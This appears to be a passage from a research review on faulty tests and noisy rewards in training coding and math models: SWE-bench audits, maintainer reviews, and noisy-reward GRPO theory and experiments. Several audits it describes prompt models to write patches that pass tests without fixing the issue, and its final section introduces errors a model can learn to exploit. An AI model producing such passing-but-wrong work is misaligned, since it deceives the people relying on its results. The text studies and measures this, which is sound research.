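The software that runs the tests can also be at fault. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers judge patches, describes UTBoost, an audit that corrected the program for reading SWE-bench's test logs. That correction alone changed the verdict on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified.

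### Why the admission check misses both errors

The usual admission check runs the tests on only the reference solution, which must pass, and the original code, which must fail. It therefore can't detect whether the tests reject other correct programs (false negatives) or accept other wrong ones (false positives).

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, SWEPatchTest, takes test suites that models wrote for 619 tasks and runs them on 82,579 patches besides the references. The best system's tests distinguished the original code from the reference on 59% of tasks, but they also gave the right verdict on every other sampled patch on only 9% of tasks. That standard is strict, and the verdicts counted as right came from the benchmarks' own tests, which have errors too. Developers' tests may do better, but passing the admission check is clearly much easier than judging a varied set of patches correctly.

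### Tasks that accept a wrong patch, and patches that are wrong

Audits of false positives report two rates that are easy to confuse: the share of tasks whose tests accept at least one wrong patch, and the share of passing patches that are wrong. Suppose models submit 20 passing patches for each of 100 tasks, and exactly one patch is wrong on 77 of the tasks and none on the rest. Then the tests for 77% of tasks accept a wrong patch, but fewer than 4% of passing patches are wrong.

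In *RoboBugBench*, a benchmark for repairing robot software, Tuzikov (2026) cites two figures for SWE-bench Verified: 77% of tasks accept at least one incorrect patch, and 29.6% of passing patches behave differently from the reference. Neither figure is the share of passing patches that are wrong, because the first counts tasks, and the second counts patches that can differ from the reference and still be right. The second figure comes from an audit called PatchDiff, which found differences in 260 of 877 passing patches. Wu and colleagues report that the audit's reviewers examined 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

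In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured both rates. To find tasks whose tests accept a wrong patch, Rajan gave a model the issue, the tests and the start of the reference fix for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and asked for patches that would pass without solving the issue. A second model then wrote inputs for comparing each passing patch with the reference fix. A task counted only if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference on at least one input. This ruled out 3 of the 14 tasks where Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to have succeeded, because it had only written the reference fix.

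With that check, Claude Sonnet 4 found, for 22.4% of the tasks, a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%, averaged over three runs, or 32.0% if it saw none of the reference. The rate therefore depends on the model searching for such patches as well as on the tests, and will probably rise as models improve. Sonnet 5.5's rate was 21.8% when counting only patches that behaved differently on an input the issue describes.

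Rajan examined how often passing patches are wrong when nobody has asked the model to cheat. SWE-smith is a public collection that includes 5,016 recorded sessions used to fine-tune a coding agent, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the reference fixes, excluding any that were identical. Of the 873, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4% did so on an input the issue describes. A model then reviewed the 19.4% and judged about a third of them, or 6.9% of the sample, to be wrong fixes. One of the wrong fixes loaded only 400 of the 589 components it was supposed to. Many of the patches not judged wrong differed harmlessly, for example in the order of their output.

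The table sets these results beside others from the same paper and from *SWE-ABS*.

| Audit | Sample | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan | 49 tasks, SWE-bench Verified | Task accepts a patch that behaves differently from the reference | 57.8% |
| Rajan | 112 tasks, DeepSWE | Task accepts a patch that fails an extra test the reference passes | 8.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 passing patches, SWE-bench Verified | Patch fails stronger tests | 19.8% |
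| Rajan | 873 passing patches, SWE-smith | Patch judged wrong by a model | 6.9% |
| Rajan | 485 passing patches, R2E-Gym | Patch judged wrong by a model | 5.4% |
| Rajan | 384 passing patches, Open-SWE-Traces | Patch judged wrong by models | 2.3% |
| Rajan | 1,344 passing patches, DeepSWE | Patch judged wrong by models | 0.9% |

SWE-smith, R2E-Gym and Open-SWE-Traces are training collections, and DeepSWE is a benchmark. On DeepSWE, the share of tasks that can be fooled is about nine times the share of submitted patches found to be wrong. (Whether training pushes models towards such patches is a separate question, taken up later.)

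No person checked Rajan's verdicts on the training data. In three reviews, models put the rate of wrong SWE-smith patches between 6.4% and 10.5%. These figures are low partly because a patch counts only if it differs from the reference on a described case and a reviewer then calls it wrong. Rajan notes that another audit, TestJack, used different models and a different rule and rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts.

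### What stronger tests reject

Yu and colleagues instead wrote better tests. They collected every passing patch from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and had GPT-5 add tests in two stages. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code near the fix that the existing tests didn't run. It then wrote subtly wrong versions of the fix, kept those that still passed, and added tests to catch them.

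The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%, spread over about half the tasks. The leading agent dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Harder tasks apparently don't come with better tests, since scores fell by an average of 16.5 points on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, slightly more than the 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

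Some rejected patches may be correct, because GPT-5 could see the reference fix when it wrote the tests. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 where new tests required details of the reference fix, and corrected those tests. Without those 53 tasks, there are still 1,683 rejections, or 15% of the patches. Yu and colleagues call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate, but Wu and colleagues point out that it is a share of tasks, not of correct patches. Yu and colleagues also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of mistake. They attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, but had no category for patches that were correct.

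A low rate can mean only that the audit was less thorough. UTBoost's extra tests rejected just 105 of the same 11,041 patches, less than 1%. The evidence suggests that at least several percent of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified are wrong, and perhaps as many as a fifth if every behaviour implied by the reference counts as required. The training collections seem to have lower rates, though Rajan's stricter rule accounts for some of the difference.

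### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI's first audit, published in February 2026, covered 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- 35.5% had tests that required implementation details the task doesn't specify, as in the pylint example.
- 18.8% had tests for features the description doesn't mention, as in the SymPy example.
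- 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered tasks that models tend to fail, and those are more likely to have unfair tests. It corresponds to about 82 of the 138 audited tasks, so at least 16% of all 500 tasks have such flaws, and nobody audited the other 362.

Models sometimes pass unfair tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of Django. A high score on such tasks partly measures whether a model has seen the reference solution before.

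OpenAI's July 2026 audit examined the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which cover several programming languages. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts to solve them. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task in its repository and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task, and 249 were found to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use it.

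"Broken" tasks include those whose tests reject correct programs and those whose tests accept incorrect ones. The best models were already passing 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed many of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that miss incomplete fixes, and the two reviews differed most on this category. It was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Both figures may be low, since neither review looked at tasks that the filter had cleared.

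### What remained after a repair

The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro then repaired it. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe how they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The work included 404 hours by 23 engineers. The paper counts each task under its main defect:

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or environment at fault | 228 | 19 |
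| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
| Instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The engineers' rule was that the instruction must state every behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the reference implements it. In one task, a program lists the applications installed on a Mac. When it can't read an application's name, the tests expect "Sample", but a reasonable reading of the original instruction gave "Sample.app". No system had solved the task with that instruction. Once the instruction included removing ".app", all five tested systems solved it.

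Some repairs were checked much better than usual. For tasks corrected during the engineers' review, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference, wrote a solution from the new instruction alone. The repair was kept only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This directly tests for false negatives because it supplies a correct program other than the reference.

The process tested for false positives less thoroughly. One audit looked for gaps by reading the tests without running them, and the other examined only failed attempts, which can't reveal a wrong patch that passes. The engineers also chose not to write new tests, so they discarded most of the tasks where they noticed a gap. In one discarded task, a storage function that did nothing would have passed its tests.

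After the repair, the reference passed on all 642 tasks and an empty patch failed on all of them. Rajan then sampled 100 of the tasks and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for patches that would pass without doing the task. On 23, a patch passed the hidden tests but failed an extra test that the reference passes. On another 35, a patch passed the hidden tests, but comparing it with the reference didn't settle whether it was right. These are shares of tasks, not of submitted patches, so they don't mean that 23% of the passes behind the top score of 99.4% are wrong.

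Adding tests to close such gaps is difficult. When Rajan had a model write tests to block known wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified, 105 of the tests ran properly, but 65 of those failed on the reference solution. Stricter checks can also reject more correct programs. Tuzikov tested several rules for judging a simulated robot's behaviour on 11 fake repairs and 5 correct ones. One rule caught 4 of the fakes and accepted every correct repair, while a stricter rule caught 7 but rejected one correct repair. The numbers are small, but this trade-off is a reason for audits to report both kinds of error together.

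### What maintainers would accept

In software projects, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it, so passing the tests doesn't guarantee acceptance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

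The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

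The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't fix the issue properly, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, such as being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. Only the first two make a passing patch a false positive, because a patch with poor style can still be correct unless the project's conventions count as part of the specification. Compared with its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more passing patches that didn't fix the issue properly. With Claude 4 Opus, many failures shifted from failing the tests to failing on quality alone, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on quality.

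Maintainers are noisy judges too, but noise alone can't explain METR's result. They accepted only 68% of the fixes their own projects had already accepted. In an older study that Wu and colleagues describe, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. But if METR's maintainers had rejected patches at random, they would have merged 68% of the models' passing patches as well, and the adjusted gap would be zero. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Even if the true figure were 55%, near the bottom of the plausible range, METR's results would still imply a gap of about 16 points.

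Bias is harder to rule out than noise. The maintainers may have recognised some of the old fixes, and the human authors could revise their work after feedback, while each model had one attempt. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write patches that maintainers would merge. The models are also more than a year old, so the gap may be larger or smaller today.

The 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, provided a small check on how often tests reject good patches. Maintainers would have merged a failing patch for only one issue, though with so small a sample the true rate could be almost 20%. They could also reject a working fix for its style, so the result misses some working fixes that the tests rejected. OpenAI found unfair tests in a much larger share of the tasks it audited, 59.4%, but it had chosen tasks that a strong model often failed.

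### What tests miss about later changes

Tests of current behaviour also can't show how easy the code will be to change. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SlopCodeBench*, using 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, an agent receives a new specification and has to extend its earlier code. In one problem, the agent builds a code-search tool that handles only Python at first, then two more languages, and later another three. A first version with Python's rules hard-coded throughout can pass every test at the first stage, but needs extensive rewriting at the second. A reward based on the first stage's tests would score that version the same as one designed to be extended.

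The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they gave each function a weight:

$$\text{weight} = \text{complexity} \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}}$$

Complexity here is a standard count of the independent paths through a function, which rises with each added branch. Erosion is the share of total weight in functions with complexity above 10. For example, a 100-line function with complexity 16 has a weight of 160. If the rest of the program is ten 16-line functions with complexity 2, each has a weight of 8, and erosion is 160/240, or 67%.

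Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. No model passed all the tests at every stage of any problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 human-written Python projects. The verbosity comparison is probably somewhat unfair, because the researchers based the patterns for verbosity partly on wasteful code written by agents. The erosion comparison doesn't have this problem, but established projects differ from small exercises in other ways.

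The study doesn't establish that erosion caused the later failures, since later stages also require more. It does show that the decline is hard to prevent with instructions. Instructions to write cleaner code reduced initial verbosity by up to about a third, but the code then got worse at the same rate as without them, and the agents passed slightly fewer tests.

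## Why learning can survive random errors in the reward

When tests misjudge programs, training rewards some wrong programs and penalises some right ones. The model can still improve because training adds up the effects of many programs. If right programs pass more often than wrong ones, they earn more reward on average, and the model becomes more likely to write them. This argument applies to random errors, whose probability depends only on whether a program is right, not on the task or anything else about the program. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how fast a model learns under such errors and tested the result on Python tasks.

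### How errors shrink the advantage

Let FN be the verifier's false-negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects, and FP its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, combines the two:

$$J = (1 - \mathrm{FN}) - \mathrm{FP}$$

J is the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that decides by coin toss has a J of 0. J is negative if wrong answers pass more often than right ones.

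Suppose a share *b* of the model's answers to a task are wrong. The share that passes is then

$$q = (1-b)(1-\mathrm{FN}) + b\,\mathrm{FP} = (1-\mathrm{FN}) - Jb$$

Each reward is 1 or 0, so the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts the mean reward q from each reward and divides by σ. A right answer earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP, so their expected advantages are

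$$\text{right: } \frac{(1-\mathrm{FN}) - q}{\sigma} = \frac{Jb}{\sigma} \qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{\mathrm{FP} - q}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-b)}{\sigma}$$

Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of J/σ.

For example, a verifier with 20% false negatives and 30% false positives has a J of 0.5. If half of 100 answers are right, it passes 40 of the 50 right ones and 15 of the 50 wrong ones. The mean reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.50, so each passing answer gets an advantage of +0.90 and each failing one gets −1.11. Right answers average 0.8 × 0.90 − 0.2 × 1.11, or about +0.5, and wrong ones average about −0.5. The errors halve the gap between them from 2.0, the value for a perfect verifier, to 1.0, but training still favors right answers on average.

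### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad and colleagues then derived how the share of wrong answers changes during training. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the rate of change is

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[b(1-b)]^2$$

where η is the learning rate. One factor of b(1 − b) is there because an update needs both right and wrong answers to compare. The other is there because training adjusts the log-odds of an answer, and a change in log-odds barely moves a probability that is already close to 0 or 1.

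Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether the share of wrong answers rises or falls. If J is positive, the share falls towards zero. If J is zero, the model drifts by chance. If J is negative, wrong answers take over and the model collapses. Rad and colleagues call the positive case "rate, not fate", meaning that noise delays learning but doesn't change where it ends.

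They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. That is right while half the answers are wrong, but the delay grows as the model improves. With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks towards zero as failures become rare, and dividing by it magnifies the effect of the few that remain. With false negatives, some right answers always fail, so σ stays large. By the equation, training with the verifier in the example takes about 2.3 times as long as with a perfect one to cut the share of wrong answers from 50% to 10%, and about 4.6 times as long to cut it to 1%. Delays of that size matter when the training budget is fixed.

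The error rates found in audits of test suites imply fairly high values of J. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 are right and all pass, while 10 of the 60 wrong ones also pass. A fifth of the passing attempts are then wrong, which is near the top of the range for SWE-bench Verified, but the false-positive rate is only 10/60, or 17%, so J is 0.83. But J can be much lower on individual tasks than on average. If a test requires an unstated function name, nearly every right answer fails, and J for that task is close to zero even if the rest of the suite is good.

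### What the formula assumes

The model must already produce a correct answer sometimes. If all its answers to a task are wrong, b(1 − b) is zero, and the reward has nothing to reinforce. More training doesn't help with such a task, even with a perfect verifier.

The formula also describes only the average update. A real group has perhaps 8 or 16 answers, so individual updates differ from the average by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the group size. Rad and colleagues also treat each task separately, whereas in a real model an update on one task changes the answers to others. Most importantly, the formula assumes that the verifier is equally likely to reject any right answer and equally likely to accept any wrong one. A model can learn to produce the particular wrong answers that a verifier accepts, and J measured beforehand doesn't capture this.

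Even when the assumptions hold, the model may lose variety. If a task has several kinds of right answer, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. The remaining wrong answers instead become equally common, which slows their removal.

### Flipped rewards on Python tasks

To test the formula, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python tasks with eight answers per task. They ran the tests on the answers, treated the results as the true rewards, and then flipped each reward at random with set probabilities. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The table shows the share of 594 other tasks that the trained models solved in one attempt. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

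| J | False positives | False negatives | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model moved in the predicted direction in every row, but not at the predicted speed. A J of −0.1 should change the model more slowly than a J of 0.3, yet it destroyed almost all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that a worsening model writes longer answers, which hit the length limit and score zero even when they might have been right. These false negatives lower J further.

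The experiment gives stronger evidence about how noise affects the rate of learning than about how it affects the final result. When training stopped, scores were still rising in all the runs with a positive J, but the noisy runs hadn't caught up with the clean one. Rad and colleagues therefore leave open where the noisy runs would have ended.

The two settings with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and the one with only false positives did worse. Rad and colleagues connect this to their result on the late stages of training, but that result would favor the setting with only false positives, because it says learning finishes faster when there are no false negatives. The standard deviation is a better explanation. On a task where 87% of the answers are wrong, about the average for the untrained model, the gap J/σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. Groups of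 eight narrow the difference, because with only false negatives, nearly three-quarters of the groups contain no passing answer and the model learns nothing from them. Allowing for that, the gaps are about 0.75 and 0.60, respectively.

The result reverses on easy tasks. If 87% of the answers are right, the two gaps swap, and false negatives are more harmful than false positives. The finding that false positives are more harmful at equal J therefore seems specific to tasks the model usually fails.

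### Four ways of flipping test results

Real verifier errors often come in clusters. A wrong expected output, for example, affects every answer to a task in the same way. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared four patterns of error on MBPP, whose tasks have three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. With a set probability, the researchers flipped one of the following:

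- each test result separately
- all three results for one answer
- the results of one test for every answer in the group
- every result in the group.

They drew new flips each time a task came up again, so no error was permanent.

Flipping a whole group has a simple effect. In the group of eight leap-year functions from earlier, the three that pass get an advantage of +1.29 and the five that fail get −0.77. If every result flips, the three get −1.29 and the five get +0.77, so every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

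$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At 10% noise, 80% of the expected signal remains, and at 30% noise, 40% remains. These fractions equal J because both error rates are p. They apply to the average signal before clipping, which limits how far one GRPO step can move a probability, so they don't give the exact change in the model.

The main experiment trained Qwen3 8B on 374 tasks with three to six runs per noise level. The table shows the average share of tests passed on 90 other tasks at two fixed points late in training. The untrained model scored 0.487.

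| Groups flipped | Expected signal left | Score | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.890 | – |
| 5% | 90% | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 80% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 15% | 70% | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 60% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 25% | 50% | 0.876 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 40% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 20% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
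| 50% | 0% | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The losses are small at noise levels up to 30% and large from 40%. At 50% the runs differed enormously, but their best scores averaged 0.599, still above the untrained model's score. One reason is that the researchers never flipped the −0.25 penalty for an answer without a proper code block, so the model could learn to finish its answer and format it correctly even when the test results were useless. Better formatting may also explain part of the improvement at lower noise levels, but the records are not enough to separate that part from the rest.

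Gupta and Joshi cite this study as showing that training tolerates group flips up to 15%. The study's current version explicitly claims no general threshold. A loss of almost three points at 15% or 20% noise is within its intervals, which cover only the variation between runs on the same 90 tasks. A single-run check on multiple-choice science questions also found little harm, with scores of 0.600 without noise and 0.603 at 30% noise.

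The pattern of the flips mattered too. The next table gives the best and final scores when the flip probability was 10%.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B, best / final | GLM4 9B, best / final |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no noise) | 0.900 / 0.884 | 0.905 / 0.884 |
| Every result in the group | 0.891 / 0.883 | 0.900 / 0.895 |
| One test, for every answer | 0.893 / 0.881 | 0.891 / 0.869 |
| All tests, for one answer | 0.864 / 0.863 | 0.866 / 0.835 |
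| Each result separately | 0.854 / 0.852 | 0.875 / 0.864 |

Errors shared by the whole group did less harm than the same rate of errors scattered within it. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but this ranking fits the mathematics. Suppose one answer in 16 is right and rewards are pass or fail. Flipping all the rewards in some groups leaves 80% of the expected gap between right and wrong answers. Flipping rewards separately makes one or two wrong answers pass in a typical group, which raises σ. By Rad and colleagues' formula, only 54% of the gap then remains. If half the answers are right, σ doesn't change and both patterns leave 80%.

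Plesner and colleagues also varied false positives and false negatives separately, but this part of the study can't show which is worse. In each group, one random draw decided whether all passes became failures, and another decided whether all failures became passes. If only one of these happens, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. If both happen, all the advantages reverse. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of each outcome, so the current version of the paper makes no recommendation, although Gupta and Joshi cite the study for the advice that trainers should prioritise precision, the share of accepted answers that are right.

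### Two models as verifiers

Plesner and colleagues then replaced the test runs with a verifier, a language model that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real test results. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, its score peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 by the end of training, while the rewards from the verifier kept rising.

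Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of the right answers, so a low rate of false negatives wasn't enough to prevent the decline. The smaller verifier had lower precision, but precision also depends on how many right answers the trained model writes, and each verifier judged a different model's output in a single run. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that false positives caused the decline, but it does show that an overall error rate is of little use for judging a verifier whose mistakes depend on the code it reads.

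### Where noise did lasting harm

Most other studies of noisy rewards concern mathematics, where a program compares the model's final answer with a known one. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) chose questions at random and flipped the reward for every answer to them. When they did this to 40% of questions, Qwen-2.5-7B's score on a standard set of problems rose from 5% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

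Llama-3.1-8B did much worse. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed at 30% flips, although J was still 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the model's poor results to weak reasoning ability, since it learned poorly even from clean rewards. A model that rarely produces a right answer gives a noisy reward little to reinforce, so chance errors can outweigh the average signal.

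In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) found losses in more models. They used the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the models' accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model and problems | No noise | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
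| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

At a J of 0.3, Qwen3-4B lost more than half its accuracy while Llama-3.2-3B lost almost none, the reverse of what Lv and colleagues' results would suggest. Neither J nor the model family is enough to predict how much accuracy a model will lose.

El Mansouri and colleagues also proved that noise lowers the final accuracy when training includes a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour. Noise weakens the pull of the reward but not that of the penalty, so the two balance closer to the starting behaviour. "Rate, not fate" assumes no such penalty, so the two results are consistent. Rad and colleagues derived a similar balance point when they added one.

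Under the theorem, the accuracy lost to noisy rewards can be large or small, depending on the penalty weight. Suppose a model starts out right half the time and the verifier has 20% false negatives and 30% false positives. By El Mansouri and colleagues' equation, a penalty weight of 1 would stop the model at 74% accuracy, compared with almost 100% with clean rewards. With a weight of 0.1, the model would reach almost 100% with either noisy or clean rewards. The large losses in the experiments may therefore be due more to limited training and other choices in the set-up than to the effect the theorem describes. For example, the main runs left out clipping, and Gupta and Joshi note that restoring it in a short test raised the accuracy of a noisy run by about six points.

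Noise can also damage abilities that the training never tested. Gupta and Joshi report that in one experiment from *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), training Llama-3.2-3B on noisy mathematics rewards cut its score on a set of science questions from 73.9 to 43.9. A theory that treats each task separately can't explain such a loss.

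### Correcting for known error rates

If a trainer knows the error rates, a simple formula makes the average reward right again. Cai and colleagues call it the backward correction, and El Mansouri and colleagues use the same one:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \mathrm{FP}}{J}$$

With 20% false negatives and 30% false positives, J is 0.5, so a pass now gets a reward of (1 − 0.3)/0.5 = 1.4 and a failure gets −0.3/0.5 = −0.6. The average reward is 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 for right answers and 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0 for wrong answers. Individual rewards are still wrong as often as before, and they vary more, especially if J is small.

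Standard GRPO cancels this correction. Subtracting the group's mean removes the shift, and dividing by its standard deviation removes the change of scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either leave out the division or divide by an estimate of the noise-free standard deviation. If they leave it out and use the same error rates for every task, as in their experiments, the correction divides every advantage by J. This gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty, but it doesn't change which answers in a group the update favours.

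In the experiments with artificial noise, the correction usually recovered part of the performance lost to noise. Qwen3-0.6B improved from 62.2% to 68.3% at a J of 0.3. At a J of 0.7, Llama-3.2-1B improved from 59.8% to 71.0%, which is better than its 65.7% with clean rewards. The researchers suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, which discourages overfitting. The extra weight on the reward could also explain the result.

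A real verifier's error rates have to be estimated. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of their data, inserted errors into half of the correct answers, including bugs in the programs, and measured how often the verifier detected them. On APPS, a set of programming problems, their verifier was a reward model with a false-positive rate of 53% and a false-negative rate of 23%. Correcting for these rates raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 9.0% to 10.5% and Llama-3.2-1B's from 8.6% to 8.7%. Inserted bugs may be easier or harder to detect than a model's own mistakes.

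Gains of this size may be due to chance. In one of the paper's comparisons, standard GRPO used the corrected rewards but kept its usual division, which the researchers prove is equivalent to no correction. With one of the reward models, this run scored 72.8% and the uncorrected run scored 76.5%, a difference of almost four points between equivalent procedures.

Cai and colleagues' other method, the forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate. Gupta and Joshi report that a trainer can estimate this rate during training by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues' corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points. A different approach is to make each update depend less on any single reward. *VIMPO* (2026) uses the rewards to train an estimate of how good an answer is, and bases the update on that estimate. The paper reports that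 flipping 25% of the rewards in mathematics made both this method and GRPO perform worse, but GRPO lost more.

### Random rewards in mathematics

Some models improve even when the reward is random, although J is then zero and the formula allows no systematic gain. The best-known example comes from the 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards*, by Rulin Shao and colleagues. According to Gupta and Joshi, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Most of Qwen's gain disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

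One explanation is that clipping amplifies helpful habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of a program. Another is that the model had already seen the problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that prior exposure doesn't fully explain the effect, because models also tolerated random rewards on some logic tasks they already did well. Lv and colleagues' results also suggest that training can bring out existing ability. They rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking any answers, and Qwen-2.5-7B briefly reached 70.2% before its answers became too long to finish.

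Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang replied in 2026 with *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They found that 16.4% of a set of supposedly wrong answer labels were actually correct, so training on labels that looked like pure noise could still provide a real signal. After they rechecked the labels, more noise always lowered accuracy, by an average of 1.5 points at 10% noise and 9.8 points at 100%. Their wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, so the errors were systematic, and the forward correction failed even when it used the true error rates.

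*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used similar labels, replacing the right answer with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the labels were wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems. Qwen's improvement is compatible with Zhu and Kang's result, since a model can improve on its starting point and still finish below one trained on correct labels.

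The dispute is about mathematics, and mostly about Qwen models. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used Qwen models. In Rad and colleagues' experiment on code, a completely random reward improved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.6 points.

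## Errors a model can learn to exploit

Random errors in the reward mostly cancel out over many samples, but systematic errors depend on the task or on what the model wrote, so they recur whenever the same case comes up. For example, if a verifier accepts every answer that contains a certain word, it also accepts wrong answers with that word, and more training makes the model write such answers more often.

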